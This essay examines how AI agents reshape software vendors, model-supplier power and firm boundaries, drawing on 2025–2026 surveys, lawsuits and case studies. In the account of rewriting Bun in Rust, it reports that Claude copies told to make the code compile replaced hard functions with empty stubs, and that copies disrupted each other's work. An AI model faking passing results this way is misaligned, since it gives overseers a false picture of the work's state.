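Vendors of accounting or legal software have usually sold the difficult and easy parts of a job together. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that agents are breaking up these bundles because they can connect the parts, a task customers were previously unwilling to pay someone to do. Some founders and investors now advise vendors to "go headless", which means giving up screens and menus and letting customers' agents call the software directly.

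Applied to the wholesaler, the argument gives roughly this division:

| Part of an accounting product | Can the wholesaler's own agent replace it? |
|---|---|
| Screens that lead the user through the month's work | Mostly, because the agent can plan the steps |
| Reading invoices and classifying transactions | Often, and it can buy a specialist service if it makes too many mistakes |
| Drafting the owner's report | Yes |
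| The ledger itself | No, although the agent can read it and propose entries |
| Records of evidence and approvals | Not reliably, if it has to assemble them afterwards |
| An accountant's signature | No |

The lower half of the table consists mostly of what *Redrawing the AI Map* called accountability assets. Hydari and Muzaffar add an explanation of why profits tend to go to their owners. An invention that competitors can easily copy earns little by itself, so the money goes to the owners of the things needed to sell it. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens were better placed to build a business on it because they had factories, service networks and hospital customers. Similarly, if any good model can classify a transaction, a vendor will struggle to charge much for classification but may still be able to charge for a ledger that auditors trust.

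Many vendors will end up selling both kinds of product. A legal software company might offer citation checking as a component that any agent can call, while keeping control of the process lawyers use to approve briefs. Hydari and Muzaffar point to Hyperscience and Rossum, which built complete systems for extracting data from documents. Their core technology increasingly works as a component of larger systems. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, bought Rossum in May 2026.

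The division can also change. Lawyers now use software to review large collections of documents, and automated advisers manage investment portfolios, although American regulators still hold them to an investment adviser's duties. Hydari and Muzaffar expect responsibility to move when outputs become standardised, statistics are enough to verify them, and regulators and customers accept the change. These examples make the argument plausible, but they don't show how quickly accounting will follow.

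Breaking up a bundle doesn't guarantee a smaller bill. If the wholesaler's agent can replace every part except the ledger, the ledger's vendor faces no competition and, in the example, could charge the full $350 for the ledger alone. The wholesaler benefits only if it can move its records to another ledger.

In the example, cheap matching services also leave customers with more money to spend on the ledger, so a ledger vendor that can charge what it likes has no reason to keep them out. If it restricts them anyway, it must have another reason. It may fear that an agent that can read the whole ledger can also copy it into a competitor's product, it may earn money from something that agents skip, such as advertising, or it may have real concerns about security.

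### Model developers that compete with their customers

An accounting vendor usually has to buy access to a model, and the model's developer may sell a competing product. If the developer has no rivals, mark-ups build up here too. Suppose the developer charges the vendor $w per customer, and the vendor has a monopoly on closing books. The vendor's most profitable price is then (700 + w)/2. Given that response, the developer earns the most by charging $350, and the vendor charges its customers $525. Only 175 firms buy, and the developer earns $61,250. It could earn $122,500 by closing the books itself for $350 per customer.

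A developer with this much power therefore has a strong reason to compete with the vendors it supplies. Buyers may benefit from lower prices, but those vendors lose their business. The developer may not need a better product to win if it can stop supplying them with the model.

The clearest test of this in 2026 involved Cursor, an AI coding tool that OpenAI had supplied with models for almost four years. In June, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

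On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not give it any new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

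IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision also had a commercial advantage, because it turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, so the cut-off would have hurt Cursor's own offering more than it hurt users.

OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor's access to its models never took effect. OpenAI extended the access when the deadline came, and on December 2 it made a new agreement with SpaceX, Cursor's owner, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the product will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger restrictions on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

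The reversal fits OpenAI's stated concern about its terms, since OpenAI got stronger protections, but it also fits a wish for revenue. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more sales before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase. Neither company has confirmed this. A small accounting vendor in the same position would have had much less to bargain with, and might have spent those 76 days looking for another model.

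### How hard it is to change models

Changing models is often fairly easy. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models to stop working on December 11, 2026, for companies that call them from their own software. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that most programs need only a new model name, though some settings also differ. The change can greatly affect costs, for example for an invoice service that sends a billion tokens to GPT-5 mini every month and gets 100 million back.

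| Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative | $150 |

The vendor's bill could more than triple or fall by two-thirds, depending on whether Luna reads invoices well enough. The vendor has to test Luna on its own documents to find out, and this testing will probably cost more than changing the model name. Vendors that trained a customised version of GPT-5 mini have more work to do, because their versions stop working on the same day as the original.

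These moves are between models from one developer. Switching to another developer's model also requires a new contract and probably more testing. But a vendor that has already tested two developers' models can threaten to leave, which should limit what either developer can charge. Grok Build's promise to support a variety of outside models gives its users a similar choice.

This protection depends on developers competing with each other. In a proposed class action in California, AI users accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, separate itself from the case. The ruling doesn't establish that the accusation is true.

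### Amazon and the agents that shop there

A customer's agent is of little use if it can't access the systems it needs. When an agent uses a customer's log-in on another company's system, the question is whether the customer's permission is enough or the agent also needs that company's permission. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which is mainly about shopping, raises this question, but it applies to other systems too.

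Amazon sued in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, an agent could break the law by entering a customer's account against the site owner's wishes, even if the customer had allowed it. The appeals court lifted the order on August 4 for the reasons described earlier. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

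On September 10, the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026).

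*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that the judge had cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove them. As in the appeal, the technical details could decide the outcome. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) advises companies that build agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use.

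Amazon also started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a message saying the agent violated the conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon argues that outside applications should identify themselves and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also says Muse seems to capture and store customers' log-in details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods.

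Perplexity has a different explanation, complaining that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both explanations could be right. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who is logging in to its customers' accounts, but it also objects that agents skip its personalised pages, which has little to do with security.

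A permission system could solve the security problem but not the commercial one. Even if an agent identified itself, proved that the customer had authorised it, and stored no passwords, Amazon might still prefer that people do their own shopping.

The company that runs the wholesaler's ledger could use the same methods. It could ban outside agents in its terms, block them with software, or charge for access. Suppose it charged two cents each time an agent or service read a transaction. Six services that each read all 400 transactions would cost the wholesaler $48 a month in access fees, while one agent that read them once and kept notes would cost $8. This charge would favour long-horizon agents over separate services, but it would favour the company's own agent even more if that agent could read the records for free.

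Companies that collect data for others also face lawsuits. Reddit has sued Oxylabs, a Lithuanian firm that it accuses of scraping data (copying it automatically from web pages) for Perplexity. In December 2026, a federal judge in New York largely refused to dismiss the claims (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). The judge didn't accept the company's legitimate uses as a reason to drop it from the case. An agent vendor that can't get data from the owner may therefore have trouble getting it from someone else.

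### Open protocols and default choices

MCP lets any matching service connect to any agent that supports the protocol, but the company that runs the agent decides which service the agent tries first. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this company can gain a great deal of power over specialists without owning the protocol or signing a contract with them. It can build its own matching function, change its default, or stop supporting a whole category of tools.

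It can also learn from the specialists by watching which tools customers use, where those tools fail, and which answers people correct. Contracts limit this somewhat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default, but they can still see which functions are popular and worth copying.

OpenAI has changed its rules for outside services more than once. In 2023 it let companies such as Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, offer plug-ins for ChatGPT, but later ended the programme. In 2025 it launched a checkout inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on completed purchases. It now recommends that most developers send customers to an outside checkout, and limits its own to selected partners and tests. Companies that had adapted to the old rules had to adapt again, though the changes may have been sensible responses to how people used the products.

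A protocol can also become a bottleneck. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek list this as one way a market of small specialists could become centralised again. If the owner of a popular protocol added features that worked only with its own products, specialists would have to pay for them or lose customers. Klein and Wieczorek expect the layer that connects agents to become cheap and standardised, but they also predict a small number of massive orchestrators. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because a few companies that controlled access to most customers would have little reason to keep their fees low.

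Cournot's arithmetic is the same whether the essential input is a step in the accounts, a database or an application that chooses among services. If all six steps were competitive but customers could reach the vendors only through one company's agent, that company could charge $350. If the ledger also had no rival, the total would rise to $467. Adding a single essential model supplier that set its fee separately would raise it to $525.

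Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialists to work with several companies' agents and to keep a direct relationship with their customers. Specialists with enough bargaining power can also negotiate for advance notice of technical changes and help moving if the partnership ends. Similarly, a buyer such as a wholesaler will find it much easier to refuse a price increase if it keeps its own copy of the ledger in a format other products can read and occasionally tries a second agent on last month's accounts.

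## What firms have deployed so far

A wholesaler that uses an agent only to chase missing receipts can truthfully tell a survey that it uses AI agents, and so can a firm whose agent closes the books on its own. To tell such firms apart, researchers need separate measures of how many firms use agents, how long the agents run unsupervised, how often people step in, and how much more the firms produce.

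### The share of firms that use agents

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people between May 4 and June 8, 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, which means going beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. This definition covers agents whether they work for two minutes or two weeks.

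An organisation counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in at least one business function. The shares for particular functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts them at 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, for organisations of all sizes. The gap between large and small organisations could arise even if their departments were equally likely to scale agents, because large organisations have more departments. If every department had a 5% chance of scaling an agent, independently of the others, a firm with ten departments would have a 40% chance of at least one doing so, and a firm with five would have a 23% chance.

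Reported adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. When McKinsey asked about types of tool instead of functions, about 20% of respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, twice the share that reported scaling agents in software engineering.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for traces of agents in code, such as configuration files and changes that name an agent as co-author. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents. The traces show that someone used an agent, but not for how long, and many GitHub projects don't belong to firms. Anthropic has since reported that the share of projects with agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, so the estimate is probably out of date.

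*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products, including how much autonomy each one has and how users can control it. It is a useful guide to what vendors sell, but a list of popular products doesn't show what share of firms use them.

### Short runs and frequent checks

The best evidence on whether firms choose bounded services or long-horizon agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. They defined agents as systems that combine foundation models with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. Companies including Accenture, Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work for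 IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, so most of these "agents" were closer to what Schluntz and Zhang call workflows. One system helps clinicians get approval from health insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

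In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. These limits make sense if errors compound, since an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 90% chance of finishing ten steps without an error.

The teams also restricted what agents could do. Some could only read data and write reports for an engineer. Of the systems, 52% served the firm's own employees, who could catch mistakes before they reached a customer. Waiting for a person was rarely a problem, because 15 of the 20 systems could work in the background and some ran overnight. Gwern's argument that human approval slows agents down too much is therefore weak for most of these products.

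The sample is small and came largely through the researchers' contacts and events linked to Berkeley. Only 60 people answered the question about steps. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Anthropic has far more data, but only about its own models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, along with sessions of Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. The figures are self-reported, and Claude did the classifying. Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, which could include the wholesaler's payment service.

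Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Although many turns were short, people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, Anthropic reported in a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions.

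Experienced users supervised Claude Code differently from newer ones. Newer users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would fit the earlier calculation that checking every action wastes money if most are right. Users who got bad results may also have given up before their 750th session, which would leave mostly those who had reason to trust it.

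People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that customers' own agents took on the simplest tasks, and in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The true share with human review may be higher, because Anthropic can't see checks that customers make later.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites, with caveats, METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours. For an 80% chance of success, the estimated task length falls to 27 minutes, so many of the users who kept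 a close watch were probably right to do so.

Stronger models have come out since Anthropic and Pan et al. collected these data. Typical runs may be longer now, and the ten-step limits may partly reflect what 2025 models could do.

### More code and fewer human reviews

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The study counts any use of Cursor or Claude Code, so it measures the effect of AI coding tools in general, not of agents alone.

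The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI is estimated to account for only part of this increase. The main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Most of the gain came gradually as developers used the tools more, and the announcement had little effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

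By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code. If the multiple of 1.46 is right, about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests were extra, at roughly $60 each. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but the figure excludes Cursor's fees and the time people spent on review.

The strain appeared in review. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The table below applies the reported review rates to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

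| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but many faults never lead to a reversal, and people who look at less code may notice fewer faults.

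The result fits the earlier account of checking, in which a firm checks less often when work gets cheaper and checks are expensive. But some of the reviews done before the change may have added little, since about half of pull requests were approved without comment both before and after it.

He and colleagues regard this company as a favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. Even so, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Coupling is a plausible reason for the difference, since old code often has more hidden connections between its parts. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

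*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that other companies have run into the same shortage of reviewers. One of them, StrongDM, has told its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### From code to finished products

More code is useful only if it ends up in something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. Research centres at Wharton and in Chicago helped pay for the study, which also used internal data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner and the seller of its Copilot tools. The study separates autocomplete from agents that work alongside a developer and agents that take a task and work alone until it is complete. Adopting all three had these estimated effects:

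| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The three economists explain the decline by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a missing reviewer. A simple version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the effect is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort and Y the finished output:

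Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

Part of the decline may come from how developers count their work, since a team that publishes a version every month will have the same number of releases even if each contains twice as many improvements. The study also leaves out software that firms build for internal use. However, the economists found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

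McKinsey's survey shows a similar gap. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI.

The flat 37% is weaker evidence against agents than it looks. The question covered all uses of AI, and an organisation whose benefit grew from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years. Competition may also lead firms to pass savings on to customers. New technology can also take years to bring benefits. He and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work.

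Agents have already affected one of the choices Coase described, whether a firm makes something or buys it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Some of these products and features may be trivial, but the decisions to build them weaken Hydari and Muzaffar's assumption that few customers can build software as well as a specialist.

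### The longest projects

The most impressive published case involves Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, work he estimates would have taken a small team a year. The account is his own, and he has an interest in the result because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that Anthropic already ships the new version to its customers.

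Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning. Up to 64 copies worked at once. When the first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, Sumner had the copies divide them up. The copies then worked through the failing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run.

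Copies of Claude interfered with one another's unfinished work until Sumner banned the commands that caused this. When they were told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop them. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the process.

The 11 days are therefore the length of the whole project, not of an unsupervised run. Sumner orchestrated the work, and the copies of Claude did thousands of small tasks with definite ends, much like bounded services. The project also had nearly everything that makes such work easy to divide and check. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the written guide kept the files consistent. The existing tests made about a million checks and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. The wholesaler has no such tests for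 whether a supplier really agreed to a $50 credit. Sumner also had a new model before its release, so the project's success wasn't due to the test suite alone.

AI companies' figures on AI use in their own research are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

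OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, the news site Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Both companies sell agents and have an interest in favorable numbers, though OpenAI's figure on interventions is unfavorable.

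### Coding compared with other work

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data, while customer service, finance and other fields each made up a few percent at most. In Pan and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 44% of deployed systems served finance and banking and 48% served technology. One system could count in several fields.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. A coding agent that edits and tests a program 200 times adds 200 actions to Anthropic's total, while a support agent that looks up one order might add three. Pan and colleagues count each system once. They may also have reached an unusually large number of people in banking. Coding's lead is probably much smaller in number of deployments than in actions.

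Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were a rare case in which a compiler and tests could quickly reveal mistakes. With the agent that handles insurance approvals, mistakes show up when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Its developers have another model score its confidence in each answer, send the doubtful ones to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are often poor at identifying their own mistakes.

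Customer service lies in between. Conversations are short, and some dissatisfied customers may ask for a person, but others leave without complaining. Pan and colleagues found that firms tightly controlled agents that deal with outsiders, for example by fixing the sequence of actions or requiring human approval at critical points. Phone agents have to reply at conversational speed, which leaves little time for anyone to approve what they say, but a firm can still limit the refunds they issue.

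Financial agents vary too much to treat as one case. Claude rated the autonomy of agents trading cryptocurrency at 7.7 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for agents retrieving patients' medical records, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. An agent that prepares a report for a banker is more like the insurance system than a trading agent.

Coding may lead because code is easy to check, which is a good explanation but not the only one. Software engineers built the first agents and tried them on their own work, and AI developers train models heavily on code. Slow procurement may also hold back banks and hospitals, but it is unlikely to be the main obstacle everywhere, because large companies usually have the slowest procurement and still report more scaling than small ones.

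If novelty is the main reason, other fields should catch up as their staff gain experience, even if checking the agents' work still takes a lot of effort. If the effort of checking is the main reason, a hospital could use agents for years and still stop them every few steps. The developers in He and colleagues' study had plenty of experience by April 2026, but their company still had too few people to review the work.

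## What changes when coordination becomes cheaper

At the software company whose developers doubled their output, AI made code easy to write, but human reviewers were still scarce. Coordination costs can fall just as unevenly. Two people who both expect them to fall may disagree about whether the wholesaler will end up with six services or one agent, because they are thinking of different costs.

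### Six costs that can fall

| Cost | What gets cheaper in September's accounts | Form that gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding a service that reads Portuguese invoices | An agent that buys services |
| Contracting | Agreeing terms for a job worth a few dollars | An agent that buys services |
| Integration | Connecting a service to the ledger | Separate services |
| Context transfer | Telling the payment service about the broken crate | Separate services |
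| Context transfer | Remembering the crate in October | One agent |
| Verification | Checking a list of matched payments | Separate services |
| Verification | Checking the finished books | One agent |
| Internal supervision | Watching an agent that the firm runs itself | One agent |

Cheaper search and contracting matter most for small purchases. Suppose a tax service charges $1 to answer a question and saves the wholesaler $5 of work. If the owner spends $40 worth of time finding the service and agreeing terms, she needs ten questions to break even. If an agent can arrange the purchase for 50 cents, a single question is worth buying. An agent that does everything itself gains little from cheaper search and contracting, because it has no suppliers to find.

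Easier integration helps every form of delivery, since even a single agent has to connect to the bank, the ledger and the mailbox. Separate services benefit more because they need more connections.

Easier context transfer and cheaper verification can each favour either services or agents. If one service can easily pass the email about the crate to another, dividing the work costs less. If an agent can keep good notes for months, the wholesaler has more reason to leave the work with it. Cheap checks on each part let the owner buy parts from vendors she doesn't know, and make it worthwhile to stop an agent more often. A cheap check on the finished books lets her give one agent the whole job, provided the check reveals every earlier mistake.

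Software that reads an agent's logs and flags odd payments makes it cheaper for a firm to do work in-house. It helps much less with work the firm buys, because the firm usually can't see a vendor's logs.

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out that AI may save time on searching and paperwork but also add the costs of model errors and audits. For example, if an agent finds a supplier in seconds but the bookkeeper then spends an hour checking that it read the supplier's terms correctly, she may save no time overall.

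### Where specialisation stops

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far workers can specialise. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit. A large city has enough children with each common illness to keep a specialist busy, yet most of its paediatricians treat all the common illnesses. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. The wholesaler has the same problem with the broken crate, because nobody knows which service should deal with the missing $50 until someone has looked into it.

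In their model, a team of n people divides a job equally. Each member's net output is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of specialising, which rises with the size of the team and with general knowledge, H. C is the cost of coordination for each member. The team should grow until one more specialist adds as much to C as to B.

In a simple model, the best number of specialised services rises as coordination gets cheaper. Suppose that dividing the accounts among n services is worth a·ln n dollars a month, and that coordinating them costs λn dollars. The net gain is largest when a/n = λ, so the best number of services is a/λ. If a is $600 and λ is $100, the best number is six. The sixth service adds $109 and costs $100 to coordinate, while a seventh would add only $92.

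| | a | λ | Best number of services | Monthly gain over using just one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600 | $100 | 6 | $575 |
| Coordination costs halve | $600 | $50 | 12 | $941 |
| The gain from specialising halves | $300 | $100 | 3 | $130 |
| Both halve | $300 | $50 | 6 | $288 |

Better general models could halve a, because a service that specialises in invoices has less to offer when a general model reads them nearly as well. If coordination costs also halve, the best number of services stays at six, but the wholesaler gains only half as much by dividing the work. If an orchestrator costs $400 a month regardless of the number of services, the gain covered that cost before but no longer does. The wholesaler would switch from six services to one agent even though coordination had become cheaper.

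The doubling from six to twelve also depends on the formula. Becker and Murphy use a benefit proportional to n^θ and a cost of λn^β, with β greater than θ. Halving λ multiplies the best team size by 2^(1/(β − θ)), so the team doubles if β − θ is 1, grows by 41% if it is 2, and quadruples if it is ½.

"The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge" assumes that general knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile by helping people acquire special skills. Medicine fits this assumption well, since probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, but more than 75% of American doctors were by the late twentieth. People have to specialise partly because their time is limited, and a surgeon who operates every day can't also keep up with research on liver disease. A model can learn about both, and its developer can copy it as often as needed, so more general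 knowledge may replace specialists instead of helping them.

Another of their examples shows how this could happen. Some economists take a law degree because learning law is easier than constantly coordinating with lawyers. Far fewer health economists take a medical degree, which takes much more to earn. If one AI system can easily learn a second field, it has less need for a partner from that field.

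Becker and Murphy's teams can belong to one firm or include members from many. Twelve specialists could be twelve vendors, or twelve models that one vendor runs. The best number of specialists therefore doesn't determine the size of firms.

### Smaller firms or larger ones

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make market transactions very cheap by taking over searching, bargaining, contracting and monitoring. The five economists expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. One works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop, though the paper presents the authors' own views.

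Cheaper coordination could plausibly lead firms to outsource more, but not necessarily, because an agent that can monitor a supplier can also monitor a department. If the costs of using the market and of managing work inside the firm fall together, the boundary Coase described between the two may hardly move.

In Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, which *The Headless Firm* describes, cheaper coordination leads to larger firms. Instructions and information lose some of their content at every layer of management, which limits how many layers a firm can have. For example, if each layer passes on 90% of what the top intends, 59% survives five layers. If AI raised the rate to 98% per layer, 90% would survive five layers, and the share wouldn't fall to 59% until the firm had 26. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz refined the model in 1978 and found that managers lose less control if employees can't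 predict when someone will check on them, and software can make such random checks very cheaply.

Klein and Wieczorek accept this reasoning for work where knowledge is stable, and expect larger firms in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. They expect the opposite in medicine, law, compliance and software, where best practice changes quickly. A large firm has to test each update against the rest of its systems, while an outside specialist can update its product independently. The prediction applies only where customers can change their systems of record cheaply and the industry can agree on protocols, and it isn't obvious that accounting meets either condition.

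Better general models may also weaken specialists' cost advantage. Suppose a tax specialist spends $10,000 learning a new rule and spreads the cost over 500 clients, at $20 each. A wholesaler that would otherwise spend $10,000 learning the rule itself saves $9,980. But if its own agent can read the rule and apply it for $30, the specialist saves it only $10. Specialists would then have to compete mainly on accuracy or on accepting responsibility for errors.

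Hadfield and Koh give two further reasons why firms might grow. The first is that agents produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. If each doubling of output cut the cost of a job by 10%, a vendor with sixteen times as many customers as its rival would spend about a third less per job. This advantage depends on customers letting the vendor learn from their data, which many businesses refuse to allow.

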